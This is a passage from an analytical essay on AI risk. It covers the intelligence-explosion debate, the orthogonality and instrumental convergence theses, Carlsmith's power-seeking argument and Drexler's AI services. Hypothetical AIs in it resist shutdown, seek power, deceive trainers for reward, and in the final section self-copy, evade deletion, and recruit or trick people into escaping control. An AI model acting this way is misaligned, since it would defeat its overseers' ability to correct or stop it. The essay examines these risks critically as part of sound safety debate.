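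### When the measures disagree

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different scale in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, in which a network learns to predict a huge amount of data. Perplexity measures how well the network has learned to do this. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as if there were eight equally likely options.

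OpenAI published the logarithm of this number for 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. That looks like the start of an intelligence explosion, but Radar Digital notes that measures of what the models can do didn't accelerate as much.

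The two kinds of measure had already diverged. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same perplexity. Yet the newer model was far more capable. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, and OpenAI had made most of its progress in those years in later stages, especially by training models to reason. In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise scored almost identically on the measure that Pachocki favours, but 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities.

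The acceleration on the capability measures might come from reasoning training rather than from AI improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company then improved steadily at the new rate, as we would expect if they had adopted reasoning training at different times. If AI assistance had caused the change and $p$ were well above 1, progress should keep speeding up. A year or so of data on an index with no natural units is too little to rule out such continued acceleration.

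### Ten years of progress in six months

The disagreement about the future is largely about this loop. In a November 2026 discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project how soon to expect superintelligence. Erdil said they disagreed mainly about a software-only explosion. In such an explosion, AI systems with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data would have to keep making better use of both, through many orders of magnitude, before progress stalled. Erdil put the chance of this in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent.

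Erdil and Kokotajlo didn't need a definition of intelligence to disagree. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over the whole research process in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil described the result as something like "10 years of progress in six months", which avoids the problem of scales. If AI systems pass through the same stages in a twentieth of the time, progress is 20 times as fast, however anyone numbers the stages.

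Naam, who used Intel as a counterexample in 2010, compares forecasts with company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). For the length of real research tasks that AI systems complete with 80 percent reliability, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This is a good reason to distrust benchmark scores as a measure of how close the self-improvement loop is to closing, though it doesn't show what will happen once it closes.

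### From AI research to everything else

An explosion in $A$ would still not be enough for Good's conclusion unless it also improved other abilities. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, concedes that current systems are uneven. GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but it can't do his video editor's job. But he expects progress in AI research to spread, because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to improve translation, and it also works for images and many other things. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems.

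Patel explains this by saying that "intelligence, is general", a claim Hanson mocked. Patel's examples support the weaker but more useful claim that one method can learn many different skills if it gets suitable data. That could be true even in what Epoch AI calls a contingent world, where each skill takes separate work. An automated researcher in that world would have to do the work many times, and some of it would require information that no amount of computing can supply, such as the results of medical trials.

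This would slow the spread of improvements without necessarily stopping it. Patel adds that much of the progress in training data has come from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial examples, which people developed without being experts in the subjects covered. If that continues, AI systems that are good at AI research could improve their successors in law or biology without first becoming experts in those fields. But if a year of automated research produced models that were vastly better at training other models and no better at editing video, Hanson could reasonably question whether that explosive growth in one ability should be called an explosion in intelligence.

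## Whether the argument for AI catastrophe uses intelligence in two senses

Anyone who predicts a catastrophe needs a claim about machines' goals as well as their abilities, because even an intelligence explosion would be nothing to fear if very intelligent machines were certain to want what is good for people. The usual claim about goals is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.

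A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. In the best-known example, a superintelligent machine's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the whole Earth, including the people who built it, into paperclips.

According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, the thesis claims that at least one agent of the kind it describes is possible, but not that any particular way of building AI is likely to produce one. The thesis also doesn't imply that all moral views are equally good.

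People usually combine it with a second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would benefit from many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and improving themselves. A paperclip maker and a chess player would both do better if they had more computing power and nobody could switch them off.

### Müller and Cannon's charge

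Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument from two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

The two philosophers think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it must mean general intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. In the second, it must mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a goal set by something else. An argument that changes the meaning of its main word is invalid. For example, the argument that feathers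 are light and light things aren't dark, so no feathers are dark, fails because "light" refers first to weight and then to color.

They then try to use one meaning throughout, and run into trouble either way.

| | Any level can go with any goal | AI becomes an existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Consistent | Doubtful, because the system can't see beyond its task |
| General intelligence | Doubtful, because the system could rethink its goals | Consistent |

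If intelligence means general intelligence, the second premise is doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that surpassed us at thinking couldn't do the same.

The first premise is hard to defend if intelligence means instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level but threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes a threat when it works out that it would win more often if it had more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and perhaps if there were no humans. To work this out, it has to consider more than chess moves. Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of thinking to those of a foot soldier, who looks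 for ways to carry out an order, and a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine that could threaten humanity would have to think like the general, and they ask why it would not then think about its own final goal as well.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program, AlphaGo+++. On the standard argument, as they understand it, the program could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it could not realise that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this line between what the program could and could not realise arbitrary.

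Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is to say that no goal is better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover. They complain that people who warn about AI haven't stated or defended this assumption. The second is to say that a machine might see what is right and have no motivation to do it. They accept that this is possible, but say that it needs its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

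They accept that highly capable instrumental systems could do very great, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use them badly. They deny only that this danger comes from superintelligence, and they admit that they may be wrong.

### Häggström's reply

Two months later the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argued that both premises require only instrumental intelligence. He considered four ways a superintelligent machine might keep a bad goal.

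- It can't reflect on its goals. Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that we can.
- It can reflect on them but doesn't. He leaves this open and suspects that it depends on the design.
- It reflects on them but doesn't change them. He thinks this is what would nearly always happen.
- It changes its goals but doesn't act on the new ones. He rejects this too, because a machine's goal just is whatever it acts to achieve.

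His case therefore rests on the third possibility. Suppose something prompts the paperclip machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and until it changes its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips. If keeping its current goal would lead to a trillion paperclips and switching would lead to a million, it will keep its current goal.

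The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't judge paperclips by some more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, and that its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do.

There are exceptions in which the machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise a permanent heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The machine would agree, because that would lead to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, discusses such cases. They refute a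 strong version of the thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence and any goal are compatible in every environment. They don't refute a weaker version, which says that each pair is compatible in some environment. The exceptions aren't reassuring, because the machine's new goal is whatever the stronger party demands.

In answer to the complaint about AlphaGo+++, Häggström also argues that a superintelligent Go player could consider any statement that we can without having to conclude that it was true. More intelligence would make it harder, for example, to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, it is false that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. If it means more suffering, the program can agree with the statement and still kill everyone, because reducing suffering isn't its goal.

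Häggström concedes that most of this would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them would act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer hoped that the capacity for instrumental reasoning might lead to moral insight, whereas David Hume held that such reasoning is compatible with any final end. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, so he treats it as lowering the risk. For example, if the risk would otherwise be 10 percent and the Tall Order has an even chance of being true, the risk falls to 5 percent.

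Even that assumes that the true morality requires human survival. Bostrom considers the possibility that the right thing to do is maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this would turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which is unlikely to be human brains.

### Whether reflecting on a goal means changing it

Müller and Cannon also discussed their paper with readers of an online forum, many of whom thought it confused goals with beliefs. Under the orthogonality thesis, a machine could know that making paperclips is wrong and still make them. Müller and Cannon replied that they interpret the thesis to mean that a machine can't even consider whether making them is wrong. That interpretation seems too strong, since Bostrom's wording doesn't limit what an agent can think about.

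One reader went through the AlphaGo+++ list by imagining a person in the program's position. This person is the only real person in a simulation, and everyone they love will suffer forever unless white wins a certain game of Go. They would bribe the other player, make sure nobody removed them from the game and ignore the simulated people's pleas, even though they understood ethics perfectly well. Another reader imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become much more intelligent. Neither has to change sides, because each came to love their country through upbringing, not through a reasoning error that more intelligence would correct.

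Readers also questioned the evidence from human beings. A person who gives up chocolate after reading about fat may only seem to have changed a goal, since perhaps they always cared more about being slim and ate chocolate only as a means to enjoyment. The authors replied that they had no theory of how goals fit together, or of whether some goals must stay fixed for anyone to judge the rest. They also accepted that the first premise may be too strong, because most people who worry about AI say that it could escape control, not that it certainly would.

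Müller and Cannon are right that a machine able to outwit humanity could also think about its goals. But this ability would protect us only if the machine used it, found a reason to change its goals, changed them to ones compatible with our survival, and did so before causing a disaster. People reflect on their goals and still disagree about what matters, so we have little reason to expect every kind of mind to reach the same conclusion. The charge of ambiguity therefore fails. The argument can use general intelligence in both premises, though some moral philosophers would then dispute the second.

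Häggström's argument also has a gap, because it assumes a machine with one settled final goal. He doubts that people have such goals, and it isn't obvious that language models do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario completely separates intelligence from values. What an evolved creature learns depends on what it needs, and a language model learns knowledge and values together from human writing. This is a good reason to think that present methods are unlikely to produce a paperclip maximiser, though it doesn't refute a thesis about what is possible.

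A system with many half-formed values might well revise them, but not necessarily for the better. Häggström credits the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea that there may be more than one goal on which reflecting minds could settle, but far fewer than all possible goals. Developers would then have to make sure that a system started close enough to a good goal. Whether they can do that depends on what training puts into a system, which they can't learn from a definition of intelligence.

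### Would a truly intelligent machine know what we meant?

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell had much the same dispute, in plainer terms, in a February 2021 episode of the Munk Debates podcast, *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*. Russell argued for the motion in the title and Mitchell against it. According to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body on whose council Mitchell sat, Russell compared AI with a fixed objective to King Midas, who turned everything he touched to gold, including his food and his family. A system that maximises clicks on a web page likewise gives no weight to anything else.

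Mitchell replied that superintelligence was a long way off and that nobody understood intelligence well enough to build it. She was more worried about surveillance, bias and untrustworthy systems. Progress since 2021 has weakened her argument about timing, but she also argued that we shouldn't call a machine's intelligence superhuman if it used up the world's energy on some simple task, because it would lack common sense that any person has. In her view, a truly intelligent machine would understand what we meant. Russell answered with the orthogonality thesis, and added that it is very hard to write down everything we value as a single objective.

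Mitchell noted in Quanta Magazine in December 2022 that Bostrom never defined intelligence precisely but, like most people who work on AI alignment, relied on a definition Russell later put into words: an entity is intelligent if it chooses actions it can expect to achieve its objectives. By that definition, a machine that ignores our wishes is stupid only if ignoring them interferes with its own aims.

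Mitchell is probably right that a very capable machine would know what we meant. Language models already handle vague requests well, and a machine that couldn't work out what people wanted would find it hard to persuade or deceive them. But a machine could know what people want without caring about it. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) relays an example about AI systems that people train to get bananas. The systems might come to understand "aligned behaviour" better than we do, and might behave perfectly whenever this got them bananas, but they could still care only about bananas. They would be just as dangerous if Mitchell refused to call them intelligent.

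### Carlsmith's three properties

We should therefore be able to state the danger without the word "intelligence". Carlsmith uses the word loosely for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and says readers who object to it can substitute the list of abilities. His argument is about systems with three properties.

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
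- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or losing power over people, for example by being switched off.

AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't a planner in this sense unless it chooses its words to promote an objective of its own.

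Carlsmith relies on a narrower premise than the orthogonality thesis. He claims it will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that might, but that look good enough to use. One of his reasons is that training can produce the wrong objective even when the trainers reward the right behaviour. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, a system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. In 2021 he estimated about a 5 percent chance that all his premises would come true by 2070, ending in catastrophe. A year later he raised his estimate to above 10 percent.

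A system with strategic awareness can reason about more than its immediate task, as can a system with general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense, so it could presumably reflect on its objectives. Carlsmith's argument still works as long as some of these systems seek power anyway.

Carlsmith allows the abilities to be spread over many smaller systems, and even a planner can consist of parts that don't plan. But the parts must be connected so that the planning uses the awareness and directs the capabilities. Suppose a laboratory has one program that is excellent at designing viruses but makes no plans, and another that plans well but can only book flights. People could still misuse the first program or have an accident with it, but they would not face a system that resisted their attempts to stop it. Carlsmith thinks this resistance makes the danger unusual, and he contrasts it with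 nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reduce the list to two abilities. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, they give a functional definition of an intelligence as anything that predicts what will happen and steers towards an outcome. They compare this to calling both a rocket motor and a hamster in a wheel "engines" because they produce motion, though they have almost nothing in common inside.

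They argue that prediction has an objective standard. Suppose a system estimates an 80 percent chance that the sky is blue. If its trainers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to the right answer, it scores 0.8 on average by claiming certainty but only $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ by reporting 80 percent, so it learns to overstate its confidence. If they use the logarithm of that probability instead, reporting 80 percent gives the highest average score, and claiming certainty risks a score of minus infinity. Minds that get better at predicting the same things from the same information will therefore tend to agree.

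Steering has no such standard, because the destination can be anything. Generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, can be equally skilled. Yudkowsky and Soares summarise this as "Accuracy converges; steering does not." This restates the orthogonality thesis without referring to levels of intelligence. A moral realist could object that an accurate mind would learn moral truths. For the objection to succeed, the mind would also have to steer by those truths, which is the last part of Häggström's Tall Order.

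The danger requires a connected system that can both predict and plan toward a goal. A system that only forecasts has no goals of its own, so if the two abilities could be separated, the remaining risk would come mostly from people who acted on its forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they can be cleanly separated, because predicting well can require experiments, which take planning. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* replies that running experiments would make a weather model more accurate but wouldn't enable it to control the weather. This is a fair objection to treating skill at prediction as power, but it doesn't show that a system good at planning experiments would be unable to plan anything else.

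The two-part definition also leaves out breadth. Its proponents say that the stock market predicts share prices better than almost anyone and that the chess program Stockfish steers games to checkmate, yet neither threatens to take over the world. A dangerous system would have to predict and steer people, computers and money, so the argument depends on some range of abilities as well as skill.

### Many services instead of one agent

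*Reframing Superintelligence*, by the engineer Eric Drexler (2019), questions whether anyone needs to build such a system. Drexler describes "comprehensive AI services", in which many AI systems each do a limited job such as translating, designing or testing. Developing new services is one of these jobs, so together the systems could do anything a general superintelligence could, and even speed up AI research, without a single agent in charge.

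Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis against the instrumental convergence thesis. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, a superintelligent system can serve a small goal, such as translating one sentence. Seizing power stations for that would waste effort. He accepts that a narrow goal can sometimes justify using enormous resources, as when a machine turns all available matter into chess computers to play the best possible game. But he thinks practical tasks nearly always have limits on time and scope.

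His translation example also bears on AlphaGo+++, because broad knowledge doesn't have to bring broad or new goals. A good translator may need to know about chemistry, sport and human motives, yet it could translate a moving argument against eating meat into perfect French without changing what it does next.

In Drexler's picture, no two abilities have to occur in the same system, and no single will directs them all. A collection of services may still acquire resources and improve its technology, as a market economy does, without any agent planning it. Other dangers also remain, and Drexler illustrates one by imagining a learning system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid. Services could also help malicious people, or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous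 agent.

The main doubt is whether developers will keep the jobs separate. Carlsmith suggests they might not, because one assistant is easier to manage than separate ones for email, travel and research, and because a well-coordinated set of specialists can end up acting like a general agent. Since 2019, developers have mostly trained large general models, then adapted them to particular tasks and increasingly sold them as agents. This counts against Drexler's forecast, though people can still give a general model a small job with a clear end.

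### Dangerous without being general

An AI system could have uneven abilities and still be very dangerous. One of Carlsmith's examples is a system that is highly skilled at breaking into computers and copying itself. Suppose this system also plans ahead and understands that deletion would stop it, but fails at picture puzzles, writes dull stories and can't edit a video. It would not be AGI by most definitions, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call its intelligence strange, but none of these weaknesses would make it easier to delete.

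A weakness protects people only if it affects something the system needs to do. Suppose the system must complete five steps to spread out of control, such as breaking in, hiding and paying for computing power. If it has a 99 percent chance of completing each of four steps but only a 10 percent chance of completing the fifth, and the steps are independent, it will succeed about 9.6 percent of the time. The weakness greatly reduces its chance of success, but if it can make ten independent attempts without anyone noticing, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 64 percent. It might also avoid the difficult step by paying a person to do it or tricking them into doing it.

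Müller and Cannon could accept all this, since they grant that instrumental AI might cause a catastrophe. Someone assessing the system would need to find out which steps it can complete, whether it can get help with the others, and whether anyone would notice its failed attempts.
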